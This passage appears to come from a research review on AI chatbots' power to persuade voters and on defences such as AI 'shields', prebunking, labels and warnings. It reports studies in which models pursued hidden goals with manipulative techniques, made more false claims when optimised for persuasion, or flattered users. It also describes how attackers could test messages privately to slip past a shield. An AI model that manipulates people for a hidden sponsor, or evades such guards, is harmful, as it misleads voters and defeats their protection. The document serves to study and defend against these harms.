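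Several things limit this kind of testing. A company that runs the shield on its own servers can cap the number of checks per account and watch for people submitting many versions of one message. Frequent updates make old test results less useful. A shield that uses Ana's history may also respond differently from the copy the attacker tested. But some of these protections conflict with privacy. For example, the on-device scoring that Schroeder and colleagues propose would give every attacker with a phone a copy on which to test messages.

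Simulated users are AI systems that stand in for people in short tests of manipulation. *Cognitive security as an AI safety cause area*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, includes an argument that they help defenders more than manipulators. An unscrupulous company gains little from them because it can already experiment on its real users, while independent evaluators usually have no users to test. This is a good argument about large companies, but a small propaganda team without an audience might benefit as much as the evaluators do.

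### Misleading people with true statements

Better detection of falsehoods would not help with Thursday's leaflet, because its burglary figure is correct. Burtell and Woodside discuss two standards of truthfulness for AI. The narrow standard requires a system to avoid stating falsehoods, and the broad one also requires it not to mislead people with true statements. They consider the broad standard more desirable but less feasible.

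A narrow fact-check tests each statement separately, but the leaflet is misleading because of which facts the campaign chose to include. The more likely the campaign was to find such a fact anyway, the less weight Ana should give it. Suppose the city has 20 districts and the mayor has had no effect on crime. Burglaries will rise by chance in roughly half the districts in a given year, so the challenger can print a true and alarming leaflet in about ten of them. The mayor's campaign can print a true and reassuring one in the others. The challenger would almost certainly have found a bad district under any mayor, so the figure for that district is almost no evidence about this mayor.

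The tobacco industry used the same method on a larger scale. Alexander, drawing on an article by Tim Harford, says tobacco companies paid for accurate research into causes of disease other than smoking so that people would focus on those. Checking the studies for errors would not have exposed the strategy. Kokotajlo is fairly sure that selective reporting is a much bigger problem than fake news, though he offers no measurements.

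A rival source can correct the misleading impression by supplying the missing facts. The mayor's campaign has the citywide figure, wants people to know it, and can deliver leaflets to the same streets. Anyone can check the figure against police records, which discourages the campaign from lying in response. If Ana reads both leaflets with similar attention, she should end up with a fair picture.

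The repair fails when any of these conditions is missing. If neither candidate's housing plan has any funding, both campaigns may prefer not to mention money. Private conversations are also difficult, because the mayor's campaign cannot answer what a chatbot told Ana if it never sees it. Her shield has access to the conversation and could search for the other side's reply.

Ana can also learn from what the leaflet leaves out. She knows the challenger signed it, and the challenger would surely have printed the citywide figure if it had risen too. This reasoning depends on knowing who is speaking and what they want, so she can't apply it to a chatbot with a hidden sponsor.

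Alexander suggests bringing rivals together before they publish. In his example, two teams with opposing results on whether corrections backfire designed an experiment together and found that corrections mostly don't. He also imagines two journalists on opposite sides of the gun control debate writing a joint article containing only what both approve. A personal AI could similarly prioritise context that both campaigns accept, although this would not reveal a fact that both want to hide.

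### What experiments could settle

Most of these arguments depend on premises that researchers could test. A single experiment would apply only to the models it used, so the trend as models improve matters more than any one result.

| Premise | Result that would support it | Result that would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| A shield can match a persuader that uses equally good AI | As both sides get better models, manipulation affects shielded people no more than before | The effect on shielded people grows |
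| Knowledge of the user favours the shield | Manipulation succeeds less often when both sides have the user's history | It succeeds more often |
| Debate favours the side that is right | People who hear equal AI systems argue both sides, by any means, usually move towards the truth | The false side wins as often |
| Warnings would be reliable enough to act on | In people's real messages, false alarms are few compared with correct warnings | False alarms outnumber correct warnings, as in Ana's month |
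| Private testing defeats shields | Attackers find a message that passes and still persuades within the limits on testing | Messages that pass no longer persuade, or finding one takes too many tests |
| Rival sources repair selective truth | People who read both sides' leaflets reach the same judgements as people who saw all the figures | Their judgements depend on which leaflet they read first |

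Such experiments are easiest to score where the answer is known. Dai, commenting on Davidson's post, asked whether its defence would work on philosophical topics, where nobody has a list of statements that are certainly true or false. Many political questions are partly of this kind. Police records can show whether burglaries fell, but not how much a city should spend on police instead of housing. For those questions, a shield would have to judge how somebody argues without knowing who is right. That may not be possible either, because the line between persuasion and manipulation is blurred. *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics* (2024), a review of research on AI persuasion, suggests that how far the distinction holds up may be an empirical question.

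## Experiments on how strongly AI systems persuade

How much protection people need depends on how strongly an AI can persuade them. *Can AI Generate Useful Messages for Smoking Cessation Campaigns?*, an article on health messaging, reports that Huang and Wang pooled 121 older randomised experiments with almost 54,000 participants and found that AI and human communicators changed attitudes and behaviour about equally.

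Those experiments tested earlier systems. Current language models can shift political opinions with a single piece of text. *LLM-generated messages can persuade humans on policy issues* (Bai, Voelkel and colleagues, 2025) showed this in three experiments with 4,829 people on subjects such as a carbon tax and an assault weapons ban. The models can shift opinions further in conversation.

### What makes a chatbot persuasive

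*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest test of AI conversations meant to change political opinions, with 76,977 UK adults, 19 language models and 707 political issues. Participants rated a statement from 0 to 100, talked for two to ten turns with a model instructed to argue for one side, and rated the statement again. A control group had no persuasive conversation. Averaged across conditions, opinions ended 9.4 points closer to the model's side than in the control group. GPT-4o was 41% more persuasive in conversation than through a 200-word message, and GPT-4.5 was 52% more persuasive.

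A shift of 9.4 points is a change in a group's average agreement, not the percentage of people who changed sides. If everyone in the group moved from 30 to 39.4, the average would rise by 9.4 points, but they would all still disagree with the statement.

The "levers" in the title are things a chatbot's operator could change to make it more persuasive, such as its size. Each tenfold increase in the computing power used to train a model was associated with a gain of about 1.6 points in persuasiveness. But this trend was only clear among models that the researchers had fine-tuned for chat in the same way, not among those that companies had finished with their own methods. Post-training, the further training a model receives after learning from its main body of text, could matter more than size. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o was 3.5 points more persuasive than the August 2024 version, although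 the two were thought to be the same size.

The researchers also used 56,283 conversations to train a second model to predict how much a reply would change the participant's opinion. At each turn, the chatbot drafted at least 12 replies and sent the one with the highest predicted effect. Burtell and Woodside had foreseen this method. It added 2.3 points to the open-source models but only about 0.6 to the companies' models, perhaps because the drafts from the companies' models were too similar for the choice to matter much. The method raised a small open-source model from about 6 points to about 9, level with the older GPT-4o. Many models of that size can run on a laptop, so a propagandist doesn't need the cooperation of a large AI company.

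Instructions mattered about as much. A model told to argue with facts and evidence moved opinions by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for one told only to be as persuasive as it could. Some techniques from psychology did worse than the plain instruction to be persuasive, including moral reframing, which recasts a position in terms of the listener's own values. Information about the participant added less than half a point. Hackenburg and colleagues estimated that the best combination of all these methods would move opinions by 15.9 points, and by 26.5 among people who initially disagreed.

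A month later, between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's effect was still there.

### Conversations about candidates

Opinions on policies may be easier to change than opinions on well-known politicians. *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, 2025) tested this before the 2024 American presidential election and the 2025 Canadian and Polish elections. Each participant talked for three to five rounds with a chatbot randomly assigned to argue for one of the two leading candidates.

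AIhub's *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters in either direction* (2026) describes an experiment with more than 2,300 Americans. A chatbot arguing for Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale, and one arguing for Donald Trump moved likely Harris voters about 1.5 points towards him. In Canada and Poland, the chatbots moved opposing voters by about 10 points. The effects were probably smaller in the United States because most voters there had already made up their minds about two very familiar candidates. About a third of the effect lasted for more than a month, and the immediate effects were larger than researchers usually find for video advertisements.

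Facts and arguments about policy persuaded voters more than arguments about personality (Nature Asia, 2025). In a mayoral election like Ana's, where many voters know little about the challenger, the effect seems more likely to be close to those found in Canada and Poland than to those found in the United States, though nobody has tested this in a local election.

### Against debate champions and canvassers

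These results don't show whether AI is unusually good at persuasion or whether any able person could do the same in a long private chat. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared newer models, including Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, with people much more skilled and motivated than the usual paid volunteers. The four experiments covered 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. Three of them used ten UK policy issues, and participants did not know whether they were talking to a person or an AI. The control group chatted with an AI about something non-political. The median conversation lasted 14 minutes, about as long as Ana's on Tuesday.

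| Human persuaders | Preparation | Shift compared with control, in points | AI's lead, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 132 members of the public | None | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 19 professional canvassers | A week's notice of the issues | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| 87 top performers from a persuasion tournament | About 13 practice conversations | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions | About eight paid hours of research | 8.3 | 4.6 |
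| 43 of the same debaters after coaching | About eight more hours with a coaching tool | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The coaching tool let the debaters practise against the AI, see how much each of their earlier conversations had changed the other person's view, and read what the AI would have said at any point. Their improvement was too small to distinguish from chance. No individual debater did better than the AI once the researchers allowed for luck.

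The AI's lead over the coached debaters disappeared when the researchers limited it to human length and speed. It normally replied with 294 words in less than a second, whereas debaters wrote 54 words in about 95 seconds. This suggests that a personal AI could help shield its user by shortening and delaying a chatbot's messages. But the restricted AI still moved opinions by nearly 10 points, so this would remove only about 30% of the effect.

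In the fourth experiment, participants talked to Claude Opus 4.6 or to one of 18 fundraisers from a firm that had worked for Save the Children, and could then give the charity any part of a £1 bonus. Compared with the control group, the AI raised the average donation by 21 pence and the fundraisers raised it by about 7 pence. Because the money was real, the result is harder to dismiss as polite survey answers, though giving away up to £1 is a small decision.

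Hackenburg and colleagues contacted the participants again in September 2026, a median of ten months after most of the policy conversations. Among the 2,782 people who rated their attitudes again, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 to 0.4, which could not be distinguished from zero. About four and a half months after the fundraising experiment, the researchers could not detect a difference in new donations. A conversation with an AI can therefore still have a small effect most of a year later. In an election, the timing of a conversation may matter as much as the size of its effect, since an effect produced three days before the vote has little time to fade.

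### More claims, less accuracy

In these experiments, persuaders who gave more information tended to move opinions further. In the 2025 experiments, each additional factual claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. In the 2026 experiments, an unrestricted AI made about 37 factual claims per conversation, and the slowed AI made about 12. Across all groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims predicted nearly all the differences in how far they moved opinions.

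Hackenburg and colleagues (2025) used an automated checker to assess 466,769 of the models' claims, and it rated 81% of them accurate. On a sample, its ratings agreed closely with those of professional fact-checkers. The changes that made models more persuasive tended to make them less accurate. When given the facts-and-evidence instruction, the newer GPT-4o made accurate claims 62% of the time, compared with 78% under other instructions. Its claims were also accurate about 13 percentage points less often than those of the older GPT-4o.

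The evidence suggests that lying isn't what makes the models persuasive. When the researchers told one model to invent information, its claims became slightly less accurate, but the model became no more persuasive. David Rand, who co-wrote both this study and the one on voters, told Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters* that "it's not like lies are more compelling than truth." A more likely explanation for the false claims is that a model trying to supply as many facts as possible runs out of good ones.

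This limits what a fact-checking shield could achieve. In the most persuasive conditions, the AI made about 22 claims per conversation, of which about 30% were inaccurate. A perfect fact-checker would remove six or seven claims and leave more than 15. If each claim adds 0.3 points of persuasion, removing the inaccurate ones would cut persuasion by about 2 points out of nearly 16. This estimate is rough because the 0.3 figure is a correlation and may not hold when a shield deletes claims. Exposing the false claims might also discredit the rest of what the chatbot said. But most of the claims would remain, and they could mislead in the same way as Thursday's leaflet. Rand told AIhub that accurate claims can "still mislead by omission."

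People rarely check claims themselves. In the 2026 experiments, participants' sense that their partner had lied or made things up was almost unrelated to how much of what it said was false. They also felt they had learned as much from inaccurate claims as from accurate ones. A shield that flagged false claims would therefore alert Ana to errors she would probably not notice alone, even if it did little to change her opinion of the candidates.

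In the study by Lin and colleagues, chatbots arguing for the right-wing candidate made more inaccurate claims in all three countries. In a commentary on the study, *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, Vargiu and Nai (2025) suggest that AI persuasion can exploit imbalances in what the models "know", even when the models are instructed to be truthful. A shield built on the same model might have the same imbalances. It could then miss errors on one side of an argument or, if it caught them all, warn voters about one candidate much more often than the other. Supporters of the candidate who drew more warnings might well mistake accurate warnings for bias.

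### More manipulation without more success

This section has used the word "persuasion" so far because most of these experiments measured how far opinions moved, not whether the method was fair. Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) tried to measure the two separately in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*. They ran nine experiments on public policy, investments and health supplements, using Gemini 3 Pro and 10,101 people in the US, the UK and India.

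In one condition, the model had a hidden goal, such as winning support for a policy, and instructions to use manipulative techniques. In another, it had the same kind of goal but instructions not to deceive anyone or invent misinformation. People in the control group turned over cards that also favoured one side, so the experiments measured what a conversation adds to one-sided reading, a stricter comparison than with no message at all. The researchers asked about beliefs right after the conversation and reported the odds of a change relative to the control group's, rather than a shift in points.

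Another language model searched the policy conversations for eight techniques, among them appeals to fear or guilt, false urgency, and attempts to make people doubt their own perception. It found at least one in 30.3% of the replies when the model had instructions to manipulate, and in 8.8% when it did not. Yet the model was about equally successful in both conditions. Participants in both were more likely than the card readers to strengthen or reverse their view in the model's direction and to agree to sign a petition.

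Some techniques may have backfired. People shifted less in the model's direction in conversations where it appealed to fear or guilt, and more in conversations where it disparaged other groups. These are correlations, and the model may have appealed to fear and guilt because people were already resisting.

The second condition is harder for an AI guard that looks for manipulative techniques, because more than 90% of the replies contained none of the eight. If the techniques were spread evenly over replies, even a perfect detector would find one in only 37% of five-reply conversations, and in fewer if they came in clusters. The guard would therefore give no warning in most of these conversations, although the AI had a hidden goal and was achieving it. Whether it should give one depends on how manipulation is defined. An AI that gives relevant facts is using rational persuasion in one sense,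 but the people it talks to don't know that it is working for someone.

The results also differed by subject and country. The model did best on investments and worst on health, where one version strengthened beliefs less often than the cards did. In nearly all comparisons, participants in India responded differently from those in the US or the UK. A shield that works well in a trial on British politics may not work well for an Indian user asking about money.

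### Why findings on personalisation conflict

Ana's companion chatbot can draw on months of conversations, so it matters how much knowing a listener helps a persuader. Akbulut and colleagues note that the findings conflict. In a 2024 study by Matz and colleagues, messages matched to a reader's psychological profile were significantly more persuasive than untailored ones. In the 2025 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, personal information increased persuasion by only 0.43 points. In *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (2025), Argyle, Busby and colleagues found that tailored messages were not clearly more persuasive than a generic one.

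The studies tailored their messages in different ways. Hackenburg and colleagues gave the model the participant's starting opinion and reasons for it, and in some versions nine further details such as age and party. Their comparison group also talked to a chatbot, which could respond to whatever people told it, such as a worry about rent. Personal data should therefore add less to a conversation than to a single one-way message. Also, only very large experiments can detect an effect of less than half a point, so a smaller study can find no effect without contradicting a larger study that found one.

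Tailoring may also fail for a more basic reason. It relies on different people responding differently to the same message, and *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025) explains that this assumption is disputed. Suppose an argument about crime moves every voter by 10 points and an argument about rent moves every voter by 6. The campaign should use the crime argument on everyone, and knowing more about each voter doesn't help. If instead the rent argument moves half the voters by 10 points and the crime argument moves them by 6, either argument alone moves the average voter by 8 points, and tailoring raises that to 10.

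Rand told AIwire (*GenAI in the 2024 Elections*, 2024) that his team found targeting by a single attribute just as effective as more sophisticated approaches. A campaign that knows a voter rents her flat may therefore gain little from also learning her age and favourite newspaper.

A shield that only hid such details from strangers would probably protect Ana very little. But none of these experiments gave the persuader anything like the record a companion chatbot builds up, which includes what she is ashamed of and whose opinion she trusts. The 0.43-point estimate covers only facts collected in a survey just before one short conversation.

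### From the survey to the election

Researchers who doubt that AI will change elections can accept all of these results. In *Don't Panic (Yet)*, Simon and Altay (2025) base their case on what happens outside surveys. They cite Kalla and Broockman's review of 40 field experiments, which found that campaign contact and advertising had an average effect of zero on Americans' choice of candidate in general elections. Nine new experiments gave the same average. One advertising campaign showed about 1.7 million persuadable voters an average of 754 advertisements each over eight months and had only very small effects on turnout. Messages rarely outweigh voters' existing party loyalties and interests, and most never get their attention.

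The experiments did not have to compete for people's attention, because the participants were paid, had agreed to take part and had nothing else to do for a quarter of an hour. Those in the candidate study also knew that the AI would try to persuade them, and Nature Asia notes that the effects may not carry over to real politics. If only 2% of the voters in Ana's city had a long conversation with a campaign's chatbot, and each conversation moved an opinion by 10 points, the average opinion in the city would move by 0.2 points. If four fifths of that effect faded before Sunday, 0.04 points would be left.

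An AI that is nearly twice as persuasive as professional canvassers in a survey may still be unable to swing an election. The canvassers in the 2026 experiment moved opinions on policy by 6.9 points, but in Kalla and Broockman's review, personal contact of the kind canvassers make had no average effect on the vote. The comparison is loose, because the first result is for British fundraisers discussing policies and the second is for American campaigns promoting candidates. Hackenburg and colleagues also cite field experiments in which canvassers had lasting effects on attitudes, such as prejudice against transgender people.

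Some doubts about the experiments have weakened. If participants had only been saying what researchers seemed to want to hear, the effect should not have been detectable up to ten months later, although the researchers had not preregistered that follow-up and the remaining effect was small. In the 2025 experiments, participants could leave after two turns with their full fee but stayed for seven on average. Simon and Altay were writing in July 2025, largely about elections held in 2024, and the lack of obvious AI influence in those elections may only show that few campaigns were using conversational AI. Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) cite more recent reports of campaigns and covert influence operations using AI to hold two-way text conversations with voters.

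Distrust of an AI system may also protect people from being persuaded by it. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* (2026) describes an experiment in which ChatGPT was less persuasive in correcting misconceptions about economics when people thought it was politically biased. This protection would be weakest against a chatbot that its user likes and has no reason to distrust.

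Most of the field evidence is about strangers who interrupt people. Ana opens her companion chatbot most evenings, so it doesn't have to compete for her attention. It could bring up the mayoral race again before the effect of the previous conversation has faded. Hackenburg and colleagues list repeated conversations among the questions for future research, because nobody knows whether the effects add up, hold steady or wear off as people get used to them. If they add up, the estimates from single conversations are too low for a chatbot Ana talks to regularly, which is the case where she most needs protection.

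## Trials of prebunking, media literacy, labels and plain warnings

A personal AI shield is worth building only if it protects people better than cheaper measures do. Researchers have run many randomised trials of such measures, mostly against misinformation (false or misleading claims, such as invented news headlines). Only a few trials have tested them against a chatbot that argues with its user, and those matter most for someone in Ana's position.

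### How inoculation works

Most prebunking follows inoculation theory, which takes its name from vaccines. The teacher first warns people that somebody will try to mislead them, to motivate them to resist. The teacher then shows them a weakened example of the misleading message, much as a vaccine exposes the body to a weakened germ, and rebuts it so that they learn how to resist the real one. Older inoculations targeted one claim. Many newer ones teach people to recognize a technique such as scapegoating, which appears in many messages, so nobody has to predict what the next message will claim.

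Roozenbeek, van der Linden and colleagues (2022), in *Psychological inoculation improves resilience against misinformation on social media*, tested five videos of about 90 seconds on emotional language, incoherent arguments, false dichotomies, scapegoating and personal attacks. The videos used humorous, non-political examples. In the first five experiments, 5,416 Americans watched either one of these videos or one about freezer burn, then rated ten invented social media posts, each randomly shown in a manipulative or neutral version.

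The videos improved people's recognition of the techniques by 0.28 to 0.68 standard deviations. At 0.68, the average viewer did better than about 75% of the control group. The videos had smaller effects on which posts people trusted (0.10 to 0.32) and which they would share (0.10 to 0.22), and the smallest of these effects could have been due to chance. People can evidently get better at recognizing a technique without becoming much less willing to trust a post that uses it.

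The researchers then ran two of the videos as advertisements on YouTube, where about 967,000 people watched one for at least 30 seconds. Within 24 hours, they asked a random 30% of the viewers which technique, if any, a headline contained. They received answers from 22,632 people, about half of them in a control group that had not seen the videos. Viewers recognised the technique about 5% more often than the control group. This was slightly below the smallest effect the researchers had decided in advance to count as interesting, but each view cost only about 5 cents. The reported effect size implies a gain of at most 4.5 percentage points, so each extra correct answer cost at least about $1.10.

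But all of these headlines contained a manipulation technique, so the YouTube study could not show whether viewers had also begun to see manipulation in honest headlines. Viewers could also skip the advertisement, and those who watched 30 seconds of it may already have been more attentive than the control group.

### Better judgement or more suspicion

If people reject more false headlines after a lesson, they may have become better at telling true headlines from false ones, or they may only have become more suspicious of everything. Researchers can use signal detection theory to measure these two changes separately.

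In the newsletter post *Helping people spot misinformation*, Stafford recounts how this distinction divided the field. In 2023, Ariana Modirrousta-Galian and Philip Higham reanalysed earlier inoculation studies and concluded that the training had made people more suspicious of all news without improving their judgement. An independent study by Hoes and colleagues found the same pattern a year later.

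Proponents of inoculation answered with a larger analysis, *A Signal Detection Theory Meta-Analysis of Psychological Inoculation Against Misinformation* (Simchon, Zipori and colleagues, 2025), which pooled 33 experiments with 37,025 participants. They found that games and videos improved people's ability to tell reliable from unreliable news and did not make them more suspicious overall. This moved Stafford back towards thinking inoculation works, but he points out that the data all come from one extended research group. If the experiments share a flaw, such as false headlines that are unrealistically easy to spot, pooling them doesn't remove it.

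People who recognise manipulation well may be no better at recognising falsehood. Pennycook, Berinsky and colleagues (2024), in *Inoculation and accuracy prompting increase accuracy discernment in combination but not alone*, ran five studies with 7,286 people, using headlines based on real true and false content, some of them emotionally manipulative. A video about emotional manipulation helped people spot it but did not help them tell true headlines from false ones. When the video came with an accuracy prompt, a reminder to consider whether content is accurate, they did get better at this, because they believed more of the true headlines.

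This makes sense, because whether a headline is manipulative is a separate question from whether it is true. Thursday's leaflet gives a correct burglary figure, so a lesson about emotional language would help little with it. A lesson about cherry-picking might make Ana wonder what the leaflet leaves out, but she would still have to find the citywide figure herself.

Guo, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *A misinformation playbook sharpens judgement without breeding cynicism*, tried to teach a much wider range of techniques. They used a language model to identify the persuasion strategies in 214,646 fact-checked claims in 51 languages, then wrote a briefing on 13 groups of strategies, including borrowed authority and appeals to fear. Honest people use many of these too, so the full briefing included a reminder that a persuasion strategy does not by itself make a claim false.

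In an experiment, 749 US adults rated true claims and AI-written false ones on a seven-point scale. The gap between the two ratings was 0.23 points wider with the full briefing than with none, a difference that could easily have been chance. The briefing widened the gap by 0.42 points for claims on unfamiliar topics, but by only 0.04 for familiar ones. Belief in true claims stayed the same. This is mildly encouraging for a local election, where much of what Ana reads about the challenger will be new to her.

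The same briefing helped a language model, GPT-4o-mini, far more than it helped people, widening the gap by 1.29 points. An AI shield may therefore gain more from prebunking than its user would. But when Guo and colleagues gave a second model the strategies without the reminder, it began to doubt true claims and its judgement got worse.

Most of these experiments direct people's attention to the post they have to judge, whereas people scrolling through a feed have to notice the trick for themselves. Wang, Phillips and colleagues (2025) state their finding in the title of their paper, *Limited effectiveness of psychological inoculation against misinformation in a social media feed*. But in *Psychological inoculation protects against the social media infodemic*, McPhedran, Ratajczak and colleagues (2023) found a benefit among 2,430 people in the UK who used a simulated platform containing real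 misinformation posts. Inoculation reduced engagement with those posts more than tags marking them as false did.

The benefit may also be narrow. In an exploratory analysis, *Psychological inoculation strategies to fight climate disinformation across 12 countries* found that an inoculation focused on accuracy improved people's judgement by 0.11 standard deviations for false statements in favour of delaying climate action. The inoculation had no detectable effect on their judgement of true statements for delay, or of statements supporting action.

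### How fast the effects fade

A lesson also has to last until the voter needs it. *Psychological booster shots targeting memory increase long-term resistance against misinformation* (Maertens, Roozenbeek and colleagues, 2025) reports five experiments with 11,759 people in total, some of them followed for about a month.

The first experiment used a text about one piece of misinformation, a petition suggesting that scientists disagree about whether people are warming the climate. Readers who saw only the petition lowered their estimate of scientific agreement by about 5 points out of 100, while those who saw the inoculation text first raised theirs by about 7. Compared with the control group, the effect was 0.74 standard deviations immediately, 0.38 after eight days and 0.28 after 29 days.

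An online game in which players pretend to spread misinformation had a similar initial effect, 0.78, but it fell to 0.24 after nine days and was no longer statistically significant. A short video about emotional language had a smaller initial effect, about 0.30, but 78% of it remained after 29 days. According to the paper's abstract, the effects of videos can last a month, but according to its discussion, they lost significance within two weeks. The final video experiment supports the abstract.

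Memory of the lesson was the best predictor of how long its effect lasted. A second video nine days later that retaught people how to spot emotional language kept the effect at full strength for the month. A video that only repeated the warning about misinformation did not clearly help.

Ana could therefore watch a video on the Monday before a Sunday election and probably keep most of its benefit until the vote, but a city would have to repeat the campaign before each election. A shield has an advantage because it doesn't depend on its user's memory.

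### Tips, prompts and community notes

Media literacy teaching overlaps with inoculation but is broader, including habits such as checking who published a story. Roozenbeek and colleagues cite an earlier result in which a short text of such tips improved people's detection of false headlines by 0.20 standard deviations. They compare this with 0.28 to 0.68 for their own videos, but those figures are for recognising a manipulation technique. The videos' effect on trust, 0.10 to 0.32, seems a fairer comparison, and by that measure the text did about as well as a 90-second video.

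Accuracy prompts are shorter still, and they reduced people's willingness to share false headlines in the 20 American experiments pooled in *Accuracy prompts are a replicable and generalizable approach*. In the eight experiments that checked participants' attention, about a third of participants failed most of the checks, and the prompts had no significant effect on that group. Guo and colleagues also tested an accuracy prompt and found no significant improvement in how well people told true claims from false. Accuracy prompts may therefore change what attentive people share without improving their ability to judge what is true.

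The social network X already runs a version of the readers' notes that Forethought wants everywhere. These Community Notes work much like fact-checks, which have good evidence behind them. Wittenberg, Epstein and colleagues (2025), in *Labeling AI-generated media online*, cite research showing that labels on content fact-checkers have found false generally reduce belief in it and sharing of it, even among people inclined to dismiss the labels as biased. But fact-checks usually arrive after a claim has spread, as Guo and colleagues note, and each deals with a single claim. Notes also depend on volunteers, who may quit, and nobody can attach them to what Ana's chatbot tells her in private.

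### Labels that say who wrote a message

The European Union's AI Act requires labels on some AI-made content. Such labels might make AI messages less persuasive if people distrust AI. *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects* (Gallegos, Shani and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 1,601 Americans. Each participant read an AI-written message about a little-discussed policy, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. The researchers told some participants that an expert AI model had written it, told others that a human policy expert had, and told the rest nothing about the author.

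The messages moved opinions by 9.7 points out of 100. More than 90% of the people who were told who wrote the message believed it, yet the AI label changed the effect by only about 0.1 points compared with no label. The data were compatible with a change of up to about 2 points in either direction. The label also did not significantly change how accurate people thought the messages were or whether they would share them. The label called the model an "expert", which may have offset some people's distrust, so a plainer label could do more.

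*Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots (2026)* reports much the same for conversations. Support for a policy rose by 12.6 points when the chatbot was unlabelled and by 13.1 points when it was labelled. The experiment was large enough to rule out a label effect bigger than 3.7 points. Participants noticed the label, since 97.8% of those shown it correctly recalled it afterwards.

Labels have more effect on images than on text. Wittenberg and colleagues showed 7,579 Americans social media posts with misleading AI-made pictures. In the first of their two experiments, the label "AI-Generated" reduced belief in a post's claims by 0.14 standard deviations, and "Manipulated" reduced it by 0.27. The "AI-Generated" label had little effect on whether people said they would share the post. Labels probably matter more for images because a picture is evidence of an event only if a camera recorded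 it, while the strength of an argument, such as the case for paying student athletes, doesn't depend on who wrote it.

Labels can also reduce trust in accurate content. *Full Disclosure, Less Trust (2026)* describes research in which readers found news articles labelled as AI-generated less trustworthy, although they rated the articles accurate and fair. It also describes a study in which the label made both true and false headlines seem less accurate. *Generative AI, Health Misinformation, and Medical Deepfakes*, a review, reports that labelling corrections of health misinformation "AI-written" made them less persuasive, though strong arguments partly made up for it.

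According to research cited in *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation (2026)*, when only some items carry a warning, people find the others more credible, even if they have been told how the labelling policy works. A shield that labels swarms would have the same problem. If Ana's shield labels 35 of Wednesday's 40 accounts, she may trust the remaining five more than she would have without it.

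Labels that describe a chatbot's behaviour have also had disappointing results. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence (2026)* reports an experiment in which 2,610 people used an AI that tended to agree with its users. Labels disclosing this tendency lowered people's trust in the AI and their wish to use it again by 0.11 to 0.18 standard deviations. The labels had limited effect on how much the AI's advice influenced people, and no detectable effect on whether people felt understood and cared for. Ana's companion chatbot could probably keep much of its influence under a label like this.

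### A warning that chatbots can persuade

A warning about persuasion seems to do more. In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, a preprint that has not yet been peer reviewed, Orchinik and Rand (2026) tested a four-sentence warning shown before a conversation with a chatbot. The warning said that language models can sound confident without being accurate or balanced, and can have motives other than giving accurate information. It also said that people can "prompt" them to persuade or manipulate, and that they may emphasise one side of an issue.

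The two experiments included 3,208 Americans. In the first, 1,992 people discussed housing policy with GPT-4.1, which used either facts or emotional appeals. The researchers averaged five answers, including a choice between two charities for a $100 donation. In the second, 1,216 people discussed one of 15 political issues, such as the minimum wage or the death penalty, with Grok 4.5. The chatbot argued against each person's starting view, or in a random direction if that view was near the middle of the scale. The conversations lasted at least three exchanges.

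The warning reduced the change in people's answers by 1.8 points out of 100 in the first experiment and by 3.2 points in the second, though the second result was borderline statistically significant. Across both experiments combined, warnings cut belief change by 48.1% (95% confidence interval 36.8% to 59.5%). General trust in generative AI fell by less than a point out of 100, a drop that could have been due to chance.

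A third group in the second experiment saw the same warning and also learned which way the chatbot would argue. Their beliefs changed 3.5 points less than the control group's, which was not detectably better than the result for the general warning. Part of the case for an AI guard is that it can tell Ana what her chatbot is doing in a particular conversation, and that case is weaker if knowing the direction adds nothing. However, the plausible range for each warning's effect ran from roughly zero to nearly 7 points, so the experiment could have missed a useful difference. A guard can also point to a specific misleading claim, which this warning did not do.

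The figure of 48.1% is less certain than its confidence interval suggests. When Orchinik and Rand pooled the results in points instead of percentages, the warnings reduced change by 2.1 points. People without a warning changed by an average of 8.4 points, so the reduction looks closer to a quarter than to half. The two calculations weight the topics differently, and dividing one average by the other doesn't give a proper estimate. But the gap may mean that the warnings removed a smaller share of the change on topics where people changed most.

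The warnings could also have worked better than they seem to have. People who give an extreme answer once often give a milder one when asked again, even if nobody argues with them. Because the chatbot usually argued against people's starting views, the experiments would count some of this drift as persuasion, and a warning cannot prevent that drift.

The researchers measured opinions straight after the conversation, so the results don't show whether the warning would protect Ana's vote several days later. They also don't show whether the warning still works the hundredth time people see it, when some may have stopped reading it.

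More importantly, every chatbot in the experiments was trying to persuade people and none gave balanced information, so the experiments did not test whether a warning also makes people discount accurate AI. The question about general trust doesn't settle this, because Ana's overall opinion of AI could stay the same even if the warning led her on Friday to dismiss a correct answer about her rent. Orchinik and Rand call for research on reducing the influence of manipulative AI while preserving the benefits of accurate AI.

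They based the warning on the theory that people resist more when they recognise an attempt to persuade them. The theory would explain why a label that only identifies the author has so little effect, and it fits the subtitle of *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, which states that disclosing persuasive intent reduces persuasion. But knowing the intent is far from complete protection. In the candidate experiments by Lin and colleagues, participants knew that the chatbot would try to persuade them, and opposing voters in Canada and Poland still moved by about 10 points.

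### Comparing the measures

The effects in the table are on different outcomes, so they cannot be ranked by size alone. A dash means the studies discussed here give no figure.

| Measure | Effect | Duration | Cost | Reach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Video about a manipulation technique | Better recognition of the technique, by 0.28 to 0.68 standard deviations in experiments; mixed results on telling true from false | 78% left after 29 days in one experiment | About 5 cents a view | About 967,000 viewers in one campaign |
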